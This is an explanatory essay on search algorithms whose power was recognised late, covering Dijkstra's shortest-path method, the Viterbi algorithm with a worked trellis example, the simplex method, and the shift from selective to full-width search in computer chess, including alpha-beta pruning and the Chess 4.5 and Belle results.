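# Search algorithms in AI whose power was recognised late

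## Search algorithms, and the ways their power can be missed

A search algorithm is a procedure that generates candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to try or keep next. Such procedures find routes on road maps, decode radio signals, play chess and Go, and choose among answers from a language model (a program trained to continue text). Several turned out to be far stronger, or far more widely useful, than their designers believed. In some cases specialists took decades to agree on what the algorithm could do.

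### Generating, scoring and keeping

Route finding is a familiar example. In 1956 the Dutch programmer Edsger Dijkstra needed a problem that non-mathematicians could follow for a public demonstration of a new computer. He chose finding the shortest way from Rotterdam to Groningen. As he recalled in *An Interview With Edsger W. Dijkstra*, which Misa presented in 2010, he reduced the road map of the Netherlands to 64 cities and designed the method in about 20 minutes on a café terrace.

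The method starts at Rotterdam and records the distance to each city one road away. It then repeatedly takes the nearest unprocessed city and records the total distance through it to each city one road further on. If Zwolle is listed at 150 kilometres and a route through Amersfoort takes 145, the program keeps the shorter route. Once Groningen is the nearest city left on the list, the program can stop, because every other unfinished route is already at least as long. The candidates are partial routes, the score is the distance so far, and the program keeps one best route per city.

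In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon said that stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates to test. In chess the test is easy, since anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. Generating winning moves is the hard part: "Move generators there are; winning move generators there are not." So a player, human or machine, has to produce ordinary moves and judge them by imperfect measures.

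How much searching this takes depends on what is already built into the generator. Newell and Simon's example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could try numbers for X until one fits, or one could subtract CX from both sides, then B, then divide. With the second method every step leads towards the answer, so no search is needed. Newell and Simon also pointed out that if solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no procedure could beat blind guessing. A search can do better only where the problem has some pattern that the generator can detect and use.

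### How the possibilities multiply

The search space is the set of all candidates that an algorithm could in principle try. For a game, one can draw it as a game tree, the branching diagram of all possible moves and replies from a position. The average number of options at each step is the branching factor, which is about 35 in chess and about 250 in Go. With a branching factor of b, a tree that goes d turns deep contains b multiplied by itself d times, or b^d, lines of play. (A turn is one move by one player.)

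| Turns deep | Chess (35 moves per turn) | Go (250 moves per turn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 250 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 62,500 |
| 4 | about 1.5 million | about 3.9 billion |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | about 244 trillion |

A computer that examined a billion lines a second would search the six-turn chess tree in about two seconds and the six-turn Go tree in nearly three days. Faster hardware extends the search only slightly, because a machine 35 times as fast can look only one turn further ahead in chess.

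Before any computer played a serious game, the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated how long one would take to search through chess moves. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) assumes about 30 legal moves per position, so three moves by each side give about a billion positions. At a millionth of a second per position, which Shannon called very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for every move. Perfect play by following every line to the end of the game would require examining about 10^120 variations and take more than 10^90 years for the first move.

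A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate. An evaluation function is a rule that scores a candidate or a game position without exploring it further. Shannon's illustrative version counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. The program scores the positions where it stopped and works backwards, assuming the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

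The estimate of a chess position can be badly wrong if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. When one side has captured a queen and the other has not yet recaptured, the first side looks a queen ahead. Shannon wanted the program to keep searching such lines until the position settled.

Two ways of dealing with the size of the search tree recur throughout this history. Full-width search, or brute force, examines every legal move to a chosen depth, except those that a shortcut such as alpha-beta pruning proves irrelevant. Selective search uses a rule of thumb to pick plausible moves and examines only those. It searches deeper for the same effort, but may discard a good move that looks bad at first.

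### Computation in training and computation in use

Shannon's chess program had no training. He chose the point values himself, and all the computing took place during the game. Most current AI systems also have a training phase, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers inside a neural network) to fit a large body of data. Inference compute is the computation done afterwards, when somebody uses the system. Language model researchers also call it test-time compute.

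*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists ways to use more computation at inference while the parameters stay frozen: more samples, more reasoning steps, deeper search, more rounds of checking and more calls to outside tools. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats training and inference as separate optimisation problems. Training optimises the parameters for average performance over many problems, while search at inference looks for the best chain of reasoning for a single problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that extra computation at inference improves only the current query. However, an operator can save it for hard or valuable queries.

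Whether extra compute is better used at inference or in training is less settled. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), well-allocated inference compute can let a smaller model outperform a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks, though the gains depend on the task and on the method of searching or checking. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws several candidate answers and a scoring rule picks one. In this model, drawing more candidates beats further training when the scoring rule is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The two findings are in some tension, although "difficult" may not mean the same thing in a simplified model and on a benchmark. Under either finding, a system tested with little inference compute can look weaker than it would with a lot.

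### Four things a designer can fail to see

An algorithm's designer can fail to see that it finds the best possible answer. In 1967, Andrew Viterbi published a method for recovering a message from a noisy signal and called it "clearly suboptimal" in the same paper. In *The Viterbi Algorithm*, the engineer David Forney recounts how he redrew the problem as a search for the shortest path through a diagram and saw that Viterbi's method finds that path exactly. A proof is enough to correct this kind of oversight, without new hardware.

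People can also know that an algorithm is correct but wrongly believe that it would take too much computation to be practical. The simplex method is the clearest example. It solves linear programs, which are problems of choosing quantities (amounts of different foods, say) to minimise a cost while meeting a list of requirements. Geometrically, the permitted choices form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and if there is a cheapest choice, it can be found at a corner. The simplex method starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a better one, and repeats until no neighbouring corner is better.

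Dantzig (1987), in *Origins of the Simplex Method*, remembers thinking of corner-to-corner descent in the summer of 1947 and rejecting it outright because he assumed that moving around the outside of the solid would be inefficient. He then set the problem up in a different geometry, found what looked like a new and fast algorithm, and guessed that it would take about as many steps as there were requirements. He had the US Bureau of Standards test a variant on a nutrition problem that autumn. Soon afterwards he noticed that the new algorithm was the same method he had rejected. In his view, anyone considering corner-to-corner descent as a practical method would have dismissed it as "a very stupid idea without merit".

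Dantzig credits computers and clever programming for making the method practical, but most of all he credits good luck, because the tables of numbers in real planning problems consist almost entirely of zeros and have a convenient shape. How much computation the algorithm needed therefore depended on which problems people wanted to solve, and intuition about the geometry was a poor guide to that.

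The designer may also have too narrow an idea of where the algorithm applies. Dijkstra designed his shortest-path algorithm for a demonstration and did not publish it until 1959. He said mathematicians at the time hardly counted the problem as mathematics, because there are finitely many routes between two places and one of them is obviously the shortest. In the early 1960s he found "Dijkstra's procedure" in a German book on management science, and decades later travel planners and car navigation systems adopted it. People in other fields had noticed that their own problems were also networks with weighted links, so they could use the algorithm unchanged.

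Finally, a designer or a whole field can underestimate how much an algorithm will improve with more computation. Newell and Simon, in the same lecture, warned against relying on brute force to make up for an unselective generator. Chess programs searched trees that could reach a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon granted that no theory ruled out good chess by brute force, but thought the modest results so far made it much less promising than it had once seemed. Twenty-two years later, IBM's Deep Blue, which relied heavily on fast, deep search, beat the world champion.

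I think it would be unfair to call their judgement careless.

Search effort did grow exponentially with depth, which suggested that each extra turn would take far more computation than the last. But the arithmetic didn't include how much an extra turn would improve play, and nobody could measure that at depths the machines of 1975 could not reach.

### Three dates and a lag

Each case has three important dates. The first description is the publication in which the algorithm first appears. The first strong evidence is the earliest proof, experiment or match result that should have persuaded an informed sceptic. General recognition comes when specialists treat the capability as established, usually by adopting the method as standard, and often happens over several years. The recognition lag is the time between the first description and general recognition.

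Measuring how late an algorithm was recognised involves judgement, because the lag depends on which proposal one counts from and which capability one means. Dantzig says that Fourier in 1824, de la Vallée Poussin in 1911 and Hitchcock in 1941 proposed corner-to-corner descent for special cases of linear programming, but aroused no interest among other mathematicians. If recognition came with the 1949 Chicago conference, where economists, mathematicians and statisticians presented their work on the subject, the lag is two years from Dantzig's own proposal and 125 from Fourier's. Dijkstra's algorithm was recognised quickly as a tool of management science, but took about four decades to be recognised as a tool of navigation.

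In citation research, a "Sleeping Beauty" is a publication that goes largely unnoticed for a long time and then, almost suddenly, attracts a lot of attention (*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, 2019). *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) dates the awakening by the year in which citations burst, and finds that the top cases become important in disciplines other than the one that first published them, as Dijkstra's algorithm did. Citations would be a poor guide to some of the oversights above, though. Specialists read Viterbi's paper at once but for several years still thought the algorithm impractical.

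A long lag does not prove a mistake either. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* looks at six celebrated AI advances between 1994 and 2015 and finds that the key algorithm was on average about eighteen years old, and the key dataset less than three. One of the six is Deep Blue, whose core search algorithm had been published fourteen years earlier. The essay suggests that such algorithms were held back by a lack of data. Others may have been held back by a lack of hardware. Dantzig says that the computer made it possible to apply linear programming. The middle date, when the first strong evidence appeared, helps to interpret a lag. A long gap before that date may only mean that nobody could yet run the decisive test, whereas a long gap after it suggests that people had the evidence and did not act on it.

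Six advances picked for their publicity are a weak basis for an average. Any history of underrated algorithms has the same problem, because cases that attract attention for being surprising cannot show how common such surprises are. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes re-examined three well-regarded studies in her field that had selected their cases by outcome. When she tested their arguments on cases selected without regard to outcome, the conclusions of all three changed.

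Estimating how often algorithms are recognised late would require a list of algorithms chosen without regard to how their reputations turned out. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) comes closer to that, with 113 families of algorithms that textbook writers thought important enough to discuss, drawn from 57 textbooks. Even that list leaves out methods that never reached a textbook, and it records improvements in the amount of work an algorithm needs, but not what its designers expected. Overrated methods offer a partial check on explanations of late recognition, but they do not show how often it happens.

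## The Viterbi algorithm, from proof device to standard tool, 1967 to the 1980s

When a distant spacecraft sends data to Earth, the signal arrives so faint and noisy that the receiver misreads some of the bits (the 0s and 1s of the message). Engineers guard against these errors by sending extra bits that depend on the message. The receiver then looks for the message whose encoded form is closest to what arrived. Trying every message soon becomes impossible, because each additional bit doubles the number of possible messages. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a method that finds the closest match without trying them all.

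### Four states and five steps

The encoder for a convolutional code remembers the last few message bits. For each new bit, it sends two or more bits calculated from the new bit and the remembered ones. The encoder in the usual teaching example remembers two bits and sends two for each new bit. (Forney joked in a 1973 tutorial on the algorithm that nobody had ever illustrated it with any other code.) The first bit sent is 1 if the new bit and the two remembered bits contain an odd number of 1s. The second is 1 if the new bit differs from the older remembered bit.

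The remembered bits are the encoder's state. Two remembered bits give four states, written below with the older bit first.

| State | If the new bit is 0 | If the new bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | sends 00, moves to 00 | sends 11, moves to 01 |
| 01 | sends 10, moves to 10 | sends 01, moves to 11 |
| 10 | sends 11, moves to 00 | sends 00, moves to 01 |
| 11 | sends 01, moves to 10 | sends 10, moves to 11 |

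Suppose the message is 101, followed by two 0s that return the encoder to state 00. Starting from 00, the encoder sends 11 10 00 10 11. Noise flips both bits of the first pair, so the receiver gets 00 10 00 10 11.

A diagram called a trellis shows what the decoder does. For each moment in time it has a column of four dots, one for each state, and lines called branches join each state to the two states that can follow it. Every possible message is one path through the trellis from left to right. A branch's distance is the number of bits by which its pair differs from the pair that arrived. A path's distance is the sum of its branch distances, and the message that fits best is the path with the smallest distance.

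At every step the decoder extends each stored path by one branch and adds the branch's cost to the path's total. Where two paths meet in the same state, it keeps the one with the lower total cost, called that state's survivor, and discards the other. The table shows the survivors for this example, with their total costs in brackets. In the last two steps the new bit is fixed at 0, so fewer states are possible.

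| Step | Received | State 00 | State 01 | State 10 | State 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 0 (0) | 1 (2) | – | – |
| 2 | 10 | 00 (1) | 01 (1) | 10 (2) | 11 (4) |
| 3 | 00 | 000 (1) | 101 (2) | 010 (2) | 011 (2) |
| 4 | 10 | 0000 (2) | – | 1010 (2) | – |
| 5 | 11 | 10100 (2) | – | – | – |

At step 3, for instance, messages 001 and 101 both end in state 01. Message 001 has a penalty of 1 from the earlier steps and 2 for the new branch, a total of 3. Message 101 has 2 from the earlier steps and 0 for the new branch, a total of 2. Any continuation would add the same penalty to both, so 001 will always have the higher total and the decoder can drop it.

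After three steps, the survivor with the fewest mismatched bits is 000, which is wrong. A decoder that kept only that path would have discarded the true message, 101. This decoder keeps a survivor for every state, so 101 is still available. At the last step it has 2 mismatches against 4 for the alternative, and the decoder recovers the message despite the two wrong bits.

A 20-bit message has 2^20, or about a million, complete paths to compare. The Viterbi algorithm makes at most two extensions from each of four states at each of 20 steps, for a total of at most 160. A twenty-first bit would double the number of complete paths but add at most eight extensions.

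Each additional bit of encoder memory doubles the number of states the Viterbi algorithm has to track, and with it the storage and the work per step. An encoder with ten bits of memory has 1,024 states, and one with 20 has more than a million.

### A step in a proof

Viterbi came to the algorithm through teaching. Convolutional codes were usually decoded by sequential decoding, which follows one promising path through a branching tree of messages and backs up to try another when errors accumulate. IEEE Spectrum's profile of Viterbi, *2010 Medal of Honor Winner*, reports that his graduate students could not follow this method, and that he spent several months looking for a simpler proof before deciding that the algorithm itself needed simplifying. In *Andrew Viterbi Interview* (West, 2006), he described the result as "nothing more than a step in the proof".

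The proof gave an upper limit on the error probability of a decoder for convolutional codes. Another researcher, Yudkin, had already derived this limit for sequential decoding. Viterbi recalled, in a passage quoted in Forney's history, that he wrote the first version in March 1966 and was at one point discouraged from publishing the algorithm's details. James Massey, one of the reviewers, encouraged him to include them. The paper came out in April 1967, and Viterbi (2017) says in *The Viterbi Algorithm Demystified* that only a few specialists read and understood it.

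The procedure was complete from the start. *Viterbi's Impact on the Exploration of the Solar System*, a set of slides for his seventieth birthday, reproduces the original passage describing it. The decoder compares paths that differ only in their oldest symbol, keeps the most likely path in each group and discards the others. The passage already uses the word "survivor". Viterbi nevertheless believed that the method could miss the best message and would need too much storage to be practical.

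According to IEEE Spectrum's profile, Viterbi sensed that the algorithm could do much more, such as extracting weaker signals from noisier surroundings, but the profile doesn't date this hunch. The 1967 paper is better evidence of what he thought then, and it agrees with his later memory that nobody saw practical value in the method. He told West and Simard (2004), in *Interview with Andrew Viterbi*, that his patent attorney advised against patenting it in 1968. The attorney thought it "much too complex" and expected only the US government to use it.

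### The shortest path through a trellis

Forney read the paper as an engineer at Codex, a small company trying to make convolutional codes practical. He wanted to know why these codes usually did better than block codes, which encode a message in separate chunks. At the time people drew the possible messages as a tree, in which paths never rejoin after they split. Forney saw that paths arriving in the same state could share one point on the diagram, and he called the new diagram a trellis.

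Forney's 1973 tutorial uses the trellis to show in a few lines that the algorithm is exact. If the shortest complete path went through some state but did not begin with the survivor there, replacing its beginning with the survivor would give a shorter path, which is a contradiction. The shortest complete path must therefore begin with a survivor at every step, so the decoder never discards it.

Forney believes he then called Viterbi and told him he had been too modest. Forney wrote up the result in a technical report for NASA in December 1967, eight months after Viterbi's paper, but did not publish it in a journal until 1973. The report corrected the mistake about optimality, at least for those who saw it.

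In May 1968 Jim Omura submitted a paper that reached the same conclusion from control theory. He identified the Viterbi algorithm as a standard form of dynamic programming, which finds the best way to reach each state at one stage of a problem and uses those results to do the same for the next stage.

Viterbi independently arrived at a method that operations researchers already had. They had been solving shortest-route problems for years, and Forney's tutorial quotes a solution that Minty published in 1957. Minty's solution was to build the road network out of string, with a knot for each city and each string cut in proportion to the distance, and then pull the Los Angeles and Boston knots apart. The strings that go tight are the shortest route. A string model doesn't suit a computer, so Forney turned to the Viterbi algorithm, which he described as "also well known in operations research".

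Forney later wondered whether things would have gone differently if everyone had called the method "dynamic programming" from the beginning. The name probably would not have changed opinions about how much computation the method needed, since Omura used it in 1968 and still concluded that the method was impractical for codes with long memories. It might have helped people in other fields find the algorithm sooner, but it could also have made Viterbi's paper look like a routine use of a known technique.

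### Sixty-four states were enough

Viterbi and Omura were right that the work grows exponentially with the encoder's memory, but they did not know how much memory a useful code needed. Jerry Heller investigated this in 1968 and 1969 at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) by simulating codes with short memories. He found that a code with only 64 states, or six bits of memory, gave a gain of about 6 decibels over sending the message uncoded.

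A gain of 6 decibels is a factor of about four in power. According to IEEE Spectrum's profile, a spacecraft could therefore transmit with a quarter of the power, or from twice as far away, and be received equally well. Extracting the weakest signals would have meant tracking about 1,000 states, which took a mainframe computer, according to the same profile. Heller showed that engineers could get much of the benefit with fewer states.

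In 1970, after Heller had reported his simulations, Forney still predicted that sequential decoding would probably be the "general-purpose workhorse", even though he had proved the Viterbi algorithm optimal. In an article on coding for space communications, he wrote that the algorithm could not reach very low error rates efficiently but might suit less demanding uses, such as digitised television. He quotes the article in his history and calls it embarrassing.

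He had a point about error rates, however. For deep-space communication, JPL eventually combined the Viterbi algorithm with a second code, Reed–Solomon, to correct errors the first stage left. His remark about television also turned out better than he could have expected. By 2005 digital television sets were probably the largest users of the algorithm, and Qualcomm estimated the worldwide total at about 10^15 bits per second.

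The first hardware came from Linkabit, which Viterbi had founded in 1968 with the engineers Irwin Jacobs and Leonard Kleinrock. Heller became its first full-time employee in 1969. The company built a prototype that filled a rack, and by 1971 it had a 64-state decoder that processed two million bits per second. Forney wrote in his tutorial that the decoder used 356 integrated circuits of a common type and that a program on a minicomputer could process only about a thousand bits per second.

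The algorithm was appealing partly because it does the same amount of work for every bit. Sequential decoding can handle codes with longer memories, but it needs an unpredictable amount of computation when the signal is bad, so the receiver has to store incoming data while the decoder catches up. A Viterbi decoder repeats the same add, compare and select steps for every state, so engineers can build many identical circuits to do them in parallel. It can also easily account for how clearly each bit came through, instead of treating every bit as a definite 0 or 1.

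Manufacturing was still difficult. Viterbi told West that Linkabit designed a chip for the add-compare-select step in the early 1970s. It had only about a hundred transistors, so a decoder needed 64 copies plus other circuits. Trouble with a series of suppliers almost bankrupted the company. In the mid-to-late 1980s, Qualcomm, which Viterbi and Jacobs founded in 1985, produced the first complete decoder on one chip. Viterbi guessed that it had a few hundred thousand transistors.

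The algorithm nevertheless became part of the standard for deep-space communication during the 1970s. According to the birthday slides, JPL's spacecraft began using it with the two Voyagers in 1977, which makes the recognition lag in space communication ten years. The people closest to the work moved much faster after Heller's simulations gave the first strong evidence, and had a working high-speed decoder in about three years.

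A useful gain needed much less computation than people had assumed. In the early 1990s JPL built a far larger decoder, with 16,384 states, but by then people already accepted that the algorithm worked.

### From radio signals to speech and genes

The last misconception to be corrected was that the algorithm was only for decoding convolutional codes. About 1969, Forney was working on a telephone modem that deliberately let neighbouring symbols overlap, so the signal received at any moment depended on previous symbols as well as the current one. He devised an error-correction routine that used this dependence to gain 2 to 3 decibels. It took him a while to realise that he had reinvented the Viterbi algorithm about two years after proving it optimal. The algorithm applied because the overlap acted as an encoder, with the recent symbols as its state.

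Omura independently saw that the algorithm applied to channels of this kind. Hisashi Kobayashi developed the idea for magnetic recording, where neighbouring marks on the medium interfere with each other in a similar way, and it became standard there. It proved too complicated for most other channels with overlapping symbols, but it gave engineers a benchmark for simpler methods. Gottfried Ungerboeck, in a thesis on the same problem, found a related algorithm that passes over the data both forwards and backwards, but he missed the forward-only version. Working only forwards is a great advantage in live communication because the receiver can start decoding before the whole message has arrived.

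Forney's 1973 tutorial set out the general problem that all these cases share, which researchers now call decoding a hidden Markov model. In a Markov model, the probability of a system's next state depends only on its current state. The model is hidden if an observer can see only signals that depend probabilistically on the states. The task is to infer the most probable sequence of states from the signals.

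The Viterbi algorithm does this once every branch of the trellis has a suitable cost:

cost = −ln P(next state, given the current state) − ln P(observed signal, given that move)

Here P is probability and ln is the natural logarithm. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the minus signs reverse the order, so the path with the lowest total is the most probable sequence. In the four-state example, 0 and 1 are equally likely as the next message bit, so the first term is the same for every permitted move and doesn't affect which path is chosen. If noise flips each bit independently with the same probability, below one half, counting the wrong bits ranks the paths in the same order as the second term.

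One of the tutorial's examples is a machine that reads printed text. The hidden states are the letters on the page, and the signals are what the scanner detects. Suppose the scanner reads a clear "q" and then a smudge that looks somewhat more like an "n" than a "u". In English, "u" follows "q" so much more often than "n" does that the algorithm, combining both probabilities, chooses "u". Forney cites an experiment in which the algorithm used letter-pair frequencies to correct garbled text from a simulated reading machine. It did about as well as an earlier, more complicated method.

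Forney predicted that the algorithm would find uses in more and more areas. His list of every application he knew of included neither speech recognition nor biology.

In speech recognition, the hidden states represent sounds or parts of sounds, and the signals are measurements of the audio. The algorithm finds the sequence of sounds that best explains a recording, taking into account which sounds tend to follow which. According to Forney's history, the algorithm came into wide use for such problems during the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers often ran it as part of a training procedure that also adjusted the model's probabilities. Sarkar's *History of the Viterbi Algorithm* also highlights the algorithm's wide use in natural language processing.

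Biologists adopted the Viterbi algorithm later still. In many organisms a gene consists of coding stretches (exons) separated by stretches that the cell removes before making a protein (introns). A DNA sequence shows only the letters A, C, G and T, so the hidden states can represent the kind of region each letter belongs to. The algorithm then labels the whole sequence by finding the most probable sequence of hidden states. Forney's example is the Viterbi Exon-Intron Locator (VEIL), a program that Henderson, Salzberg and Fasman described in 1997, thirty years after Viterbi's paper.

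Forney found that by 2005 most references to the algorithm in the journals of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, were in publications on pattern analysis and related subjects, and no longer in those on communications. Researchers had also shown by then that several methods with different names and origins were closely related. In 1996 Niclas Wiberg described two general algorithms for problems of this kind and showed that one, applied to a trellis, is equivalent to Viterbi's. Later authors showed that the other includes belief propagation, which Judea Pearl had introduced for reasoning with networks of probabilities, and the Kalman smoother, which estimates continuously changing quantities from noisy measurements.

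Forney's 1967 proof that the algorithm is optimal means less in these newer fields than in radio. An engineer who designs a convolutional code knows its states exactly, but someone studying speech or DNA has to propose the states and estimate the probabilities. As Viterbi points out, the work begins with finding a suitable model. The algorithm returns the most probable path through that model, even if the model describes the speech or the genes poorly.

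## Exhaustive search in chess, 1950 to 1997

A chess program that skips a move because it looks bad may miss a good one, whereas Viterbi's decoder can safely discard the worse of two paths that meet in the same state, because both have the same possible futures. In 1950 Shannon called full-width search, which examines every move, type A and selective search type B, and he expected a type A program to be "both slow and a weak player". Full-width programs nevertheless took over computer chess in the 1970s, and Deep Blue, built in that tradition, beat the world champion in 1997.

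### Why early programs were selective

Shannon argued for selective search because he calculated that a full-width search would have to examine a billion positions, and because chess masters consider far fewer. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked a master to think aloud while choosing a move, the master considered 16 variations and only 44 positions.

Shannon's type B program would follow exchanges until the position settled, and would use a screening rule to decide which moves to examine. The rule would favour checks, captures and attacks, and become stricter deeper in the tree. Shannon warned that it must not throw out moves that merely look bad, such as putting a piece where the opponent can take it, because these moves are often very strong. He expected the computer to calculate far more than people do, and didn't want it to imitate them. But if each extra move by both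 sides multiplied the number of variations by a thousand, even a little selection would save a great deal of work.

The early programs gave little reason to doubt him. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a set of course notes, describes a full-width program on the MANIAC I computer at Los Alamos that could beat weak players, but took 12 minutes to look four turns ahead on a board of only 36 squares. A selective program on the IBM 704 looked four turns ahead in full chess in 8 minutes and played like a passable amateur. The IBM machine was nearly four times as fast and had more than ten times the memory, so this was hardly a fair comparison of full-width and selective search.

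According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, Shannon and other early programmers favoured selective search without knowing about alpha-beta pruning, which lets a full-width program skip most of the tree without changing the result.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Minimax is the usual name for Shannon's method of working backwards, in which White always picks the highest score available and Black the lowest. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has three replies to each. The scores below are from White's point of view.

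| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Black's best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +5 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

Plain minimax scores all nine positions and chooses A, which guarantees White at least +1.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same choice after scoring six replies. It scores all three replies to A and finds that White can be sure of +1. Black's first reply to B scores −7, so White already prefers A. The program skips the other two replies to B, because an even better reply for Black wouldn't change that preference. The first reply to C scores +3, which is higher than +1, so the program checks the second. That one scores −6, so the program skips the third.

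In a deeper tree the program keeps two limits. Alpha is the highest score White is already sure of, and beta is the lowest score Black can already hold White to. The program stops searching a position once its score cannot fall between them. The search still returns the same result as plain minimax to the same depth.

How much work this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with B, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions. By starting with A and checking Black's strongest reply to each move first, it would have had to score only five.

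Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the general formula for this best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975. With W moves available at every turn and a search D turns deep, the smallest possible number of end positions is:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round D/2 up in one term and down in the other. Each term counts the positions needed for half the proof. To show that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs one good move at each of White's turns but must check every reply by Black. To show that White can get no more, it must check every move by White but needs only one good reply to each. One line of play belongs to both halves, so the formula subtracts 1. In the small example W is 3 and D is 2, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

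For chess, with 35 possible moves per turn and a search six turns deep, the formula gives 85,749 end positions, against about 1.8 billion for plain minimax. Perfectly ordered alpha-beta could search eleven turns deep with about the same work as plain minimax at six. At six turns, it would cut Shannon's estimate of 16 minutes per move to about a twentieth of a second. No real program achieves this, because perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves in advance, but even imperfect ordering saves a lot of work.

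Researchers knew of the idea long before anyone analysed it fully. Newell, Shaw and Simon described pruning of this kind in 1958, and Knuth and Moore traced it to John McCarthy's group at MIT. Some early versions kept only one of the two limits and so pruned less than they could have. Marsland considers a 1963 paper by Brudno the first thorough treatment. Knuth and Moore's analysis came 25 years after Shannon's paper.

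Programmers also found a quick way to put moves in a good order, called iterative deepening. The program searches one turn deep, then starts again and searches two turns deep, then three, until its time runs out. The shallow searches take little time compared with the last one, and the best move from each search goes first in the next. Many programs also keep a transposition table, a store of positions they have already searched. When a different order of moves leads to the same position, the program can reuse the stored result, much as Viterbi's decoder saves work when paths meet. Mac Hack Six, an MIT program, had a transposition table in 1967.

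### The switch to full-width search

The program that did most to change programmers' minds was Chess, which the students Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen began writing in their spare time at Northwestern University in 1968. David Slate joined them a year later. Up to version 3.6, Chess used selective search. It ranked the moves in each position with a simple evaluation function and searched only the best few. It won the first three North American championships for chess programs, from 1970 to 1972.

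Slate and Atkin were still unhappy with the program. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes them describing the code as a mess in which even the evaluation function was hard to find, and rating the program's play as low class C, the level of a modest club player. They had also come to distrust its selection of plausible moves, although other programs used similar methods. After a suggestion from Peter Frey, also at Northwestern, they rewrote the program in 1973 and replaced selective search with full-width search, "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

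Like Shannon's type B design, the new versions followed forcing moves until the position settled, which programmers call quiescence search, but they no longer screened ordinary moves. Tech, an earlier full-width program, already worked this way, and the wiki describes the design of Chess 4.0 as in the style of Tech.

Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, writes that minimax had driven out all other approaches by the end of the 1960s. Full-width search became dominant later than that. Chess 3.6 used alpha-beta, a form of minimax, but only on the moves it had selected, and it was the reigning champion when its programmers abandoned it.

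The first results after the switch were mixed. Chess 4.0 won the North American championship in August 1973 with little testing. At the first world championship for programs, in 1974, it lost to the selective program Chaos, and Game AI Forum's *1st World Computer Chess Championship* lists it third, behind Chaos and the Soviet program Kaissa. It also lost its North American title that year. In 1975 Newell and Simon described the results of brute force as modest, which was accurate given the evidence so far.

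### Five wins in California

In July 1976 Chess 4.5 entered the class B section of the Paul Masson American Chess Championships in California. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5*, an appendix to *Chess Skill in Man and Machine*, that the program won all five games against players rated between 1693 and 1784. One opponent called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen". Frey writes that nobody was more surprised than its authors, Slate and Atkin, who had consistently rated it at about class C.

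It is unclear how surprised they should have been. In a later appendix, Frey says that early in 1976 Slate and Atkin estimated the program's rating at about 1800, well above class C. By the standard rating formula, ignoring draws, a player rated 1572 would win five games in a row against opponents rated 1740 about once in 600 attempts, and a player rated 1800 about once in 15.

It is also unclear how much a faster computer contributed. Frey says that the same version had played in the 1975 championship, but on a less powerful computer than the Control Data Cyber 170 system it now used. The tournament would be a good test of hardware if Frey is right, but Newborn, in *Summary of the ACM Sixth U.S. Computer Chess Championship*, calls the 1975 winner Chess 4.4 and says that it was already running on a "superfast" Cyber 175. The hardware may have changed less than Frey suggests, or the software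 more, or both.

Before California, Chess 4.5 had played only one human, the International Master David Levy, so there was little to compare the result with. The result may have been surprising partly because nobody had tested the program against ordinary tournament players, which could have shown how strong it already was.

Chess 4.5 removed some of the doubt in February 1977, when it ran on a still more powerful Cyber 176 and won the Minnesota Open against experts and strong class A players. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) reported that the chess establishment had held programs in contempt until the wins in California and Minnesota, and that programs were now controversial instead. Mikhail Botvinnik, who had been world champion for 13 years and was working on his own chess program, came to watch the programs' world championship in Toronto that August.

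The program still had obvious weaknesses. Levy had bet several computer scientists, including McCarthy, that no program would beat him by September 1978. In April 1977 he beat Chess 4.5, and Frey thought Levy's style had exploited the program's inability to make long-range plans. Levy later won the bet against Chess 4.7.

Strong players had more trouble against programs at fast chess. In September 1977 Chess 4.6 beat the grandmaster Michael Stean while averaging seven seconds a move. Frey called it surprising that full-width programs could compete at this speed, and thought they might be better at fast chess, relative to people, than at tournament chess. With less time the program searched less deeply, but its opponents' play evidently suffered more.

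### Belle and the value of another turn

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle at Bell Laboratories, using circuits designed for chess. In December 1978 it beat Chess 4.7, then the world computer chess champion. Frey's book gives Belle's speed as about 5,000 positions per second and its opponent's as 3,600. This difference is too small to credit the win to speed alone, because even with perfect move ordering, searching one turn deeper multiplies the number of positions by about six on average.

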